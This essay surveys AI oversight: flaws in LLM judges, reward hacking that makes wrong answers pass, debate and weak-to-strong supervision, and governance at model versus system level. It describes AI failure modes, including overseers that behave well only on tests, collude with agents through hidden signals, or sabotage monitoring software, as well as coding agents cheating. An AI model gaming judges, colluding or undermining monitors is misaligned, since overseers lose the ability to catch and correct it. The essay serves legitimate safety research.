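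The limit also concerns averages, not catching individual cases. In the best case above, the judge found every wrong answer, and a reviewer would have to read 200 answers instead of 1,000. The judge would be an excellent filter, even though it saved less than half the labels. The theorem is a good reason to keep paying for human labels when measuring the newest models, but not to stop using a model as a monitor.

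### Selection against the judge

A judge model can reject nearly all wrong answers and still accept many of them if most of the answers it checks are wrong. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 18 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 16% of the accepted answers (18/113) are wrong.

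Developers often have a model produce many answers and keep one that the judge accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts, if the system picks at random from those accepted:

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted (0.095 in the example), and s is the chance that it is accepted at all (0.113). The chance of success rises from 9.5% with one attempt to 59% with ten, but it can never exceed a/s, or 84%, because further attempts also give wrong answers more chances to be accepted.

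Retrying also changes which questions the accepted answers come from. Suppose half the questions are like those above and half are harder, so that only 1% of attempts at them are right. With one attempt per question, the model usually fails on the harder questions and submits nothing, and about 27% of accepted answers are wrong. If it keeps trying until the same judge accepts something, every question gets an answer. About two-thirds of the answers to the harder questions are wrong, so the overall figure rises to 42%.

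Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar problem with code. They accepted programs that passed a basic set of tests, then tested them more thoroughly. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Once the researchers accounted for the harm from accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. When a faulty program did more harm than a correct one did good, not using a weak model at all could be better.

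Training against a judge can do more damage, because it can change the wrong answers themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. The bias might favour long or flattering answers. Training rewards whatever raises the score, so the bias can grow while true quality stands still or falls. In the example, the wrong answers would become better at passing:

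| Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (of 900) | Right answers accepted (of 100) | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 95 | 16% |
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| 50% | 450 | 95 | 83% |

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) produced this effect with small models and school maths problems. A model judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and training favoured the answers it had accepted. The model's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. By the end, nearly four-fifths of the accepted answers were wrong. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the true solutions, the acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

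Zhou made the model answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that are correct cannot exceed the share that are wrong. In a test where the model reasoned in writing and started out 84% accurate, the gap was about nine points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model usually fails, where developers may also most want to improve it.

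Adding judges from other model families does not reliably solve the problem. In Zhou's experiment, a panel from three families accepted more than half of the wrong answers even when all three had to agree. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges wrongly reject answers because they share a doubt, the model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and using a jury does not prevent this.

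Iyengar shows that a majority vote can even increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose one wrong answer in ten is so plausible that each judge has an 80% chance of accepting it, and judges reject all the other wrong answers. Each judge accepts 95% of right answers. If 10% of all answers are right, 43% of the answers a single judge accepts are wrong, compared with 45% for a majority of three. Requiring all three to agree lowers this share to 35%, but it also rejects more right answers.

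Changing how the judge works helped far more. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 72%. The improvement held when Zhou used these verdicts for training. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself. The method offers much less when the overseer cannot solve the problem, or when two good answers may look quite different.

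A developer can also keep a set of trusted answers out of training. Zhou's hidden answers exposed the inflated acceptance rate, but this kind of check only detects the problem.

Formal checkers are the clearest exception because, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, a proof checker does not accept false proofs. A model can therefore try any number of times without accumulating wrong answers. The guarantee covers only the statement that the model proved, so someone still has to confirm that it is the statement people wanted. There is no such checker for most office work, or for whether an agent has overstepped its instructions.

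Selection is much less of a problem for a monitor whose verdicts never feed back into training or retries. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of whether coding agents cheat on programming problems, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no known cheating. The researchers caution that cheating is probably easier to spot in these problems than in large code bases. The result also tells us little about how well the judge would catch agents trained to get past it.

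### Who checks the overseer?

If an agent needs an overseer because nobody can vouch for it, the overseer may need one too, and so on. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that even a short chain of overseers ends with an evaluator that nobody has certified, and that the party being supervised cannot establish that its supervisor is adequate. In its account, these problems are the real difficulty, not the length of the chain.

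*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a theorem about a tower of AI supervisors, each checking the one below. Whether the top supervisor will keep working correctly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Adding another level creates a new top supervisor with the same problem, so no finite tower gives an algorithmically certified guarantee.

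That rules out a certificate, but it does not show that oversight is ineffective. Human institutions have the same regress, since other auditors check the auditors, and people rely on audits because they make fraud less common. An undecidability result also does not rule out verifying a particular system, especially one built to be easy to verify.

The chain can also end in something other than a model, such as a formal checker or a sample that trusted people have examined. If experts prepare 100 bad transcripts and the overseer flags 75, its catch rate on similar transcripts is probably between about 66% and 84%. The experts do the same amount of work whether the overseer then reads a thousand transcripts or a hundred million, but they have to repeat the test as conditions change. For instance, many monitors rely on readable reasoning, which Taylor and colleagues expect to erode.

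Such a test works for an overseer that makes honest mistakes. An untrustworthy one might perform well on cases it recognises as tests and let real ones through. In the worst case, it colludes with the agent to get around the people in charge. The two might exchange signals hidden in ordinary text. Even without communicating, two copies of a model with the same unwanted aim could each work out that the overseer should stay silent. The overseer would then miss the most dangerous cases, and its average catch rate would do little to reveal this.

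An overseer from a different model family is less likely to share an aim with the model it oversees, and people can recheck a random sample of the transcripts it passed. A weaker overseer may be easier to trust, though the model it oversees can also fool it more easily. Each of these measures makes collusion harder to sustain but doesn't rule it out.

The overseer may be compromised before it reads anything. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) in which Google DeepMind argues that its models are unable to scheme against their developers. The paper warns that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that will later oversee AI, a hostile model could attack the oversight itself. Developers can limit this risk by having people control changes to the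 monitoring software, although that requires reviewers who understand it.

The most general reply to these objections is that an imperfect check can still reduce risk, as long as companies do not give agents much more freedom because of it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that trust in monitoring agents, which have the same weaknesses as other agents, can make any failure broader and longer lasting. If the overseer stops a share c of harmful actions, the company loses the whole benefit once the added freedom leads agents to attempt 1/(1 − c) times as many harmful actions. That is four times as many if the overseer stops 75%, but only about 1.8 times at the 45% of the earlier example, where the agent and its overseer share faults. A company that still believes its overseer catches 90% would think it had room for a tenfold increase.

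## The case for governing the model and the case for governing the system

If a company overestimates its overseer and so gives its agents more freedom, no test of the model would reveal the mistake. This is one reason to write rules for the tools, permissions and organisations around a model. One argument for concentrating on the model itself is that only a few companies make the most capable models, and many products inherit those models' faults.

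### Few makers, many users

Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American firms build them. Inspectors could visit all of those firms in a few weeks, but they could never visit every web shop, clinic and law firm that uses the models.

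Regulators can also work out in advance which firms to watch. For a given type of model, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) correlates strongly with what the model can do, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET. Compute is fairly easy to measure, and a high compute threshold exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) writes that regulators can track the resources a company is using and roughly predict how capable its next model will be. But Caputo also sees increasing evidence that improving models by using more resources is coming to an end.

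A fault in a model can reach every product that uses it. Singhal (2026) criticises safety rules that centre on the model in *The Conscience Fallacy*, but also explains this danger. In most institutions, an important judgement passes through several people, who can catch one another's mistakes. A model puts much of that judgement into one set of parameters, so a skewed guideline in its training affects all its deployments at once unless a downstream check catches it.

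Fixing the model itself is efficient because the fix reaches every company that uses it. Suppose 10,000 similar companies use a model that sometimes reveals customers' addresses. If 80% of them install a filter that stops 90% of the leaks, 28% of all leaks continue. If the developer instead makes the model leak three-quarters less often, 25% continue, and the companies don't have to do anything.

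Users cannot repair some faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who don't favour rules centred on the model, argue that a tendency to deceive would probably arise during training, and that users could rarely detect or deal with it. Users might even be its victims. The owner of the web shop can restrict what an agent does but may have no way of telling an honest model from one that behaves well only when watched.

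Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because nobody controls the systems people then build around them. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, warns that users can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model, so releasing a dangerous one may be impossible to undo. Guardrails also sometimes fail while still in place. In the pilot run of a new benchmark, almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity.

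Teaching a model dangerous knowledge it never had is harder than removing a guardrail. Christ Church, Oxford, reports that researchers filtered biology-related material out of a model's training data so that the model would lack dangerous knowledge rather than withhold it. Only the developer can do this filtering, and it must do so before releasing the model.

This example supports the modest position in Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out either option do not help.

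### What the model cannot see

O'Keefe was replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). That essay argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file:

1. The criminal collects public information about an employee and gives it to a language model.
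2. The model writes a persuasive email about an urgent project deadline, asking the employee to click on a link.
3. The criminal adds a link to a page that steals passwords, and sends the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests of their own that models can write phishing emails. But a manager might send the same email, word for word, with a link to a real document. Only the page behind the link makes the email malicious, and the model never sees that page. The model could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write that kind of email for anyone.

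Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests for urgent emails, 100 of them from criminals, and the criminals' requests look identical to those from honest users. The model's catch rate then equals its false-alarm rate. If it refuses 30% of the requests, it stops about 30 criminals and turns away about 29,970 honest users. A more intelligent model would do no better, because the request doesn't contain the information it needs, and an overseer model that read only the email would have the same problem. But an email provider's scanner can check where a link in the email leads. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model.

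They see the same pattern elsewhere. Most questions that someone building a biological weapon would ask are about ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and biased outputs. They agree that studying the model makes sense when people rely too much on its poor legal or medical advice. The claim also has exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Intimate images of adults are closer to the phishing case, because the model can't tell whether the person consented. Many developers block all such images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthwhile because users lose far less from a ban on nude images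 than from a ban on emails.

A company that hosts a model can recover some of the missing context. A criminal can easily invent an innocent explanation for a request, so *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying the user instead, for instance by checking an institutional affiliation. The company can also look at an account's whole history, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than judging one request at a time. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a phisher, and a certain kind of request is twice as common from phishers as from other users. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to a phisher is about 0.2%. After ten in a row, if each counts as independent evidence, the chance is about 51%. Neither method works when criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers.

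The phishing example also assumes that the model does only a small part of the job. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends the messages has the whole scheme in its context, so its developer can train it to refuse. As agents take on larger tasks, this training should stop more criminals, but those who split the work between several accounts or models can still hide its purpose.

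### Accidents in which every part works

For accidents, the argument for looking beyond the model comes from system safety, a branch of engineering. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) argues that many modern accidents arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed. Her examples include the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight and that of the Mars Polar Lander.

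Another is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines plane near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to approach via Rozo, a radio beacon, and later typed "R" into the flight computer. On the approach chart, R meant Rozo. In the computer it meant a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the plane turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, any of which would account for the wrong turn, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, gaps in the airline's training and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Someone testing the chart or the computer separately could easily have missed the mismatch.

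*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose an agent in the web shop has instructions to reorder any product whose stock falls below ten. During the annual stocktake, another program sets each product's stock to zero until someone has counted it. Both work as intended, but the agent reorders the entire catalogue. Testing the model before release would not have prevented this, because reordering was the right response to the stock figures it received.

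In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that people working on AI safety confuse it with reliability, which means that a part does its job consistently. An accurate face-recognition system is reliable, but people with bad intentions can use it to marginalise a group. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, yet planes fly safely because pilots receive updated measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that something simpler may be better for many safety-critical jobs.

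Even a single machine can need different safeguards in different settings. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. The robot needs limits on the force it can use around frail residents, while in the factory the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance starts. Anyone who assesses a component without knowing its setting has to consider every possible use, and a general-purpose model has far more uses than a robot.

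These are good reasons not to certify a model as safe for every purpose, but the choice of model still matters. If a web shop's agent deletes files whenever it gets stuck, replacing its model with one that asks first makes the shop safer, even if nothing else changes. Unlike the parts in Leveson's accidents, an agent with an unwanted aim might look for a way around a restriction, so whether the restriction holds can depend on the model.

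Research on system safety also gives some reason to be cautious about adding overseers. NASA once flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, so that one could back up the other. According to Leveson, all the software problems in the flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive safety measures. They prefer to remove the hazard, or to separate the parts so that problems do not spread, as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft apart. For the web shop's customer database, this favours withdrawing the permission to delete over adding a monitor.

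Dulac and colleagues also reject the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Designers can often limit the damage without foreseeing every cause. Lifeboats, for example, can save passengers whatever causes the ship to sink.

### Capability gained after the test

A test before release measures what a model can do with the time and tools that the testers give it. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways in which other people can raise that capability later, without training a new base model:

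- **Inference gain** comes from using more computing power while the model works on an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.
- **Systems gain** comes from the software around the model, or from extra training for a narrow task. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw.
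- **Asset gain** comes from something the testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in the computing power used for training.

A simple calculation shows how extra computing power can overtake a test. If each attempt at a task is independent and succeeds with probability p, and the user can recognise a success:

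chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a tester who allows ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing a success, while a user who pays for 100 has an 87% chance. Searching for security flaws fits this description fairly well, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

The formula also supports an objection that Goemans and colleagues record. If p is only 0.01%, 100 attempts give only a 1% chance of at least one success, so the base model still limits what more computing power can achieve. Many prominent demonstrations of systems gain, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if frontier models still set the upper limit. Tests of the base model therefore remain informative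 but go out of date, especially for tasks in which many attempts help. Developers can partly adapt by retesting after release and by asking what a person with a given budget and amount of time could get a model to do.

Goemans and colleagues also propose governance at four further levels:

| Level | What it governs | Example of a measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Products that make a model much more capable | The maker of a coding assistant tests the whole product for dangerous capabilities | Finding the few products that matter among a great many |
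| Entity | The organisation that develops or provides the AI | Staff carry out an extra review before letting a model reason for much longer than usual | Compliance can become a formality |
| Agent | What people delegate to agents, and how agents interact | Each agent has an identity tag, so that people can trace what it did | Tests of one model do not show how several will behave together |
| Cloud | The rented computers on which models run | A cloud provider looks into an unusual surge in computing | Customers' privacy, and surges that have innocent causes |

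Cloud governance is the least developed of these. A provider could check its customers' identities, scan a small part of their activity or look for unusual patterns of computing. Goemans and colleagues think these measures would work best together. For example, if an automatic scan suggested work on a dangerous pathogen and the customer's computing use jumped at the same time, the provider would have better grounds for inspecting the records. Goemans and colleagues admit that the legal, technical and commercial feasibility of these measures needs much more study.

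Critics could object that all these alternatives are premature, and that pursuing them would spread scarce resources over a patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues answer that waiting until model-level governance has clearly failed would leave everyone unprepared. This is a good reason to develop and test the alternatives now, but a weaker reason to make them compulsory.

### Regulating the company

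Ball and Ramakrishnan make a detailed case for entity-based regulation, in which a law applies to a company because of the company's own characteristics rather than any particular model it has made. As an illustration, they suggest covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

The usual alternative is a threshold for training compute. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when it had more time to work on an answer. It also released the far smaller o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Compute is also becoming harder to count. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to include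 the computing power a developer uses to generate artificial training data or in a training run that fails partway through. A regulator can track a developer's spending more easily, and the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the group of models.

A law could instead apply once a model shows dangerous properties, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the same incentive in testing. A developer that tries hard to turn its model into a hacking tool may succeed and be unable to stop others from doing the same, so it might prefer not to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside organisations to lead such tests.

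Rules about models also miss some dangers within a company. A foreign government could steal a secret training method, an employee could sabotage a safety system, or managers could quietly abolish a safety procedure. Other dangers come from combining models that might not be especially dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it.

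They compare a frontier developer to a bank. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. The comparison works well for a model that the developer hosts and keeps changing. An open-weight model is more like a drug because it permanently leaves the developer's control, although its users can also modify it.

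The duties could range from regular disclosures to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. Regular disclosure would avoid the awkward problem, under model-based rules, of deciding when an updated model counts as a new one. The company would report at set intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models, and would disclose especially risky decisions between reports.

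The most common worry about rules for organisations is that a company could write a risk plan, appoint a committee and file its reports without changing anything about its agents. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years. This counts against letting companies write their own standards, but it is not a reason to leave companies out of regulation.

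Goemans and colleagues also warn that licences and other entry requirements may favour established companies. This objection is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's version, because its $1 billion threshold would exempt start-ups, although a growing company's costs would rise suddenly when it crossed the threshold. A large developer might try to stay below the threshold by dividing $1.2 billion of spending among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a manoeuvre would be obvious with so few frontier developers. Large companies might also gain influence over the rules. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Critics of that approach fear that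 the industry would capture the body or that its rules would be stifling.

Open-weight models are the hardest problem for entity-based regulation. Rules can make a company think harder before releasing a model's parameters, but they cannot control what other people do with those parameters afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination, so they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

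### What people actually disagree about

Hardly anyone proposes governing only one level. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and aligning models is worth doing, and Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for rules about models and their uses. Singhal thinks current safety frameworks make models secure without making systems safe, but accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real risks. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on the training data, the model's parameters and the surrounding system, because each has its own weaknesses. Dobbe comes closest to rejecting model-level work, but concedes that it may make models more reliable.

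They do disagree about where the next dollar or hour of effort should go. A simple way to think about this is:

share of tasks that end in harm = share in which the agent attempts something harmful × share of those attempts that the system fails to stop

If an agent attempts something harmful in 2% of tasks, and the system fails to stop 10% of those attempts, 0.2% of tasks end in harm. Halving either rate reduces this to 0.1%, so it is better to work on whichever is easier to halve. People who favour governing the model expect one change in training to help every customer at once. Goemans and colleagues expect the relative returns from such changes to fall as more capability comes from outside the base model. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor think the model can hardly reduce the rate of harmful attempts without refusing honest users too.

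The calculation assumes that the two figures are independent. If better training also makes an agent less likely to look for ways round its restrictions, it lowers both figures and strengthens the case for spending on the model. The best place to intervene probably also differs between dangers, as O'Keefe suggests. Filtering training data is a sensible way to keep biological-weapons knowledge out of an open-weight model, but it would not help with the web shop's stocktake.

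Evidence about costs is less likely to settle who should be liable when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if safety were a property of the model, a developer would be liable only when its guarantee failed. If safety depends on the setting, liability is harder to assign. They mention the principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For a phishing email, that might be the email provider. If an agent deletes a database against clear instructions, it might be the model's developer, or the shop's owner if the agent never needed permission to delete anything.

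In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers from liability for their customers' misuse if the developers opt into certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the costs of harmful uses because they profit from beneficial ones, but see no legal means of enforcing it. Singhal would divide responsibility among everyone who shaped or used the model, according to what each knew and could have done.

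A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 shows that people can agree on what happened and still disagree about this. As Dobbe (2022) recounts in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the road. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. Federal investigators acknowledged that both drivers had made mistakes, but also found that the car's design had let its driver rely too much on the automation. If a company sells the web shop an agent with a built-in overseer and advertises that nobody needs to watch it, investigators could reach much the same conclusion about the overseer.

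## Does checking stay easier than producing as models improve?

An overseer sold with an agent has to remain effective whenever the developer gives the agent a better model. Testing an overseer against a model that surpasses every expert is hard, because nobody could reliably tell whether the overseer's verdicts were right. Researchers therefore have a weaker model, or people without specialist knowledge, oversee a stronger model on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

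How good an overseer looks depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a strong model answers 84% of questions correctly. A judge that believes every answer will also be right 84% of the time. Another judge scores 60% alone and 80% after hearing the strong model's arguments. The arguments helped this judge, but it would have scored higher by believing every answer. It may still be the more useful overseer, because a judge that believes every answer never catches a mistake.

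### Strong students of weak teachers

Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. On 22 sets of two-choice language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, this closed about half the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's own best. The weak models were given the same questions but were far less capable. When the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, strong models usually closed only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, larger models trained on the same weak model's labels closed a smaller share of the gap, which suggests that weak supervision may work less well as models grow.

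The student learns some of the teacher's mistakes along with its correct labels. When the teacher was much weaker, training often improved the student at first and then made it worse. Stopping at the best point would have helped, but finding that point required the correct labels.

Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With their smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method assumes that the student's confident answers are mostly right, which is what an overseer is supposed to check.

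Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why overseeing superhuman models could be harder. The student model had already been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for work beyond human ability. A future model may also be very good at predicting what people would say, which would make human errors easy to copy.

Anthropic later set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on better training methods. Each copy could run experiments, share its findings on a forum and have a server score any method. They closed nearly the whole gap between two small models on a set of chat tasks in five days, using 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in code. The runner-up recovered 75% in mathematics and worsened the results on code.

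Claude Sonnet 4, the production model, showed no significant gain, but this result is less conclusive because Anthropic tried only the best method on it and scored the results in a simple way. According to Anthropic, the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search cheaply for training methods when they have an exact score to improve, but much weaker evidence that a weak supervisor can train a production model.

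### Debates that carry information to the judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models debated questions about a long text that the judge could not read. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that a program had checked against the text. Stronger judges reached 75.6% accuracy with debate, compared with 92.5% for a judge that had the whole text.

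Debate also did better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. The researchers assigned the consultant its answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. This is encouraging because training a model to win a judge's approval tends to make it more persuasive, and having an opponent seems to make some of that persuasiveness help the judge answer correctly.

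The judge in this experiment lacked information, but a future overseer is more likely to lack ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations across nine tasks, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

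When judges didn't have the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving judges the article worked better than debate, even for Gemma 7B, so in these tasks debate was mostly an inefficient way to convey the text.

Debate helped much less when the judge and debaters saw the same material. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with a debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but it was judging debates between copies of itself, so the result is little evidence about judges weaker than the debaters. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

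Debate still beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, because a judge that always believed it would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 84% of the text-only questions without an article. Judges then believed its wrong answers about as readily as its right ones. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy did not improve, and it was lower for the weaker judges.

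The models in this experiment had no training in debate, and the judges probably had little practice at judging debates. The debaters' developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have made them unusually bad at defending a falsehood. Training models for debate could therefore make it work better or worse than these results suggest.

### When the judge can see everything

Debate has produced better results with more recent models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested it on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution and defended it. A second copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also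 assessed solutions with a defence but no critic.

Accuracy would flatter a judge that simply accepts most solutions, so Elasky and colleagues used a measure called macro-F1. It averages two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For wrong solutions, recall is the share the judge catches, and precision is the share of its rejections that are justified. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74%. Its F1 is 85% for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only about 43%.

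| Task | Strong model (share it solves alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
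| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

The logic results are the most encouraging because the judges made good use of the critic even though they could solve few of the puzzles themselves. In the three successful pairs, the critic cut the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about the same share of right solutions as before. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting fewer wrong solutions more valuable for training than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

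Checking was easier than producing in all five pairs. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly classified 76% to 91% of the solutions. But in two pairs the critic made no clear difference, because the weaker judge was already about as good at checking. To help with oversight, a strong model therefore has to check better than the judge as well as better than it produces, and the judge has to be able to use what the model finds.

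*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case in which a critic helped a judge reject a faulty program. The program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. A subtree is a point together with everything below it. Without a critic, the judge reran the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree of n points cannot have a sum below 2n − 1. The sum is smallest when every other point is attached directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has n points and the other n − 1 subtrees have one each. With three points the minimum is 5, but the program would attempt a sum of 3. The judge checked the formula, traced this example and rejected the program.

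In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, made a table of checks that showed the program using a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence. This judge often did no checking of its own when it had a critic. Among its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one.

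Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it saw the later exchanges. A single critique takes much less compute than a full debate, so developers may prefer it for labelling answers. Before relying on it, they could test on a small sample with known answers whether the critic checks answers better than the judge does, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge examines the objections.

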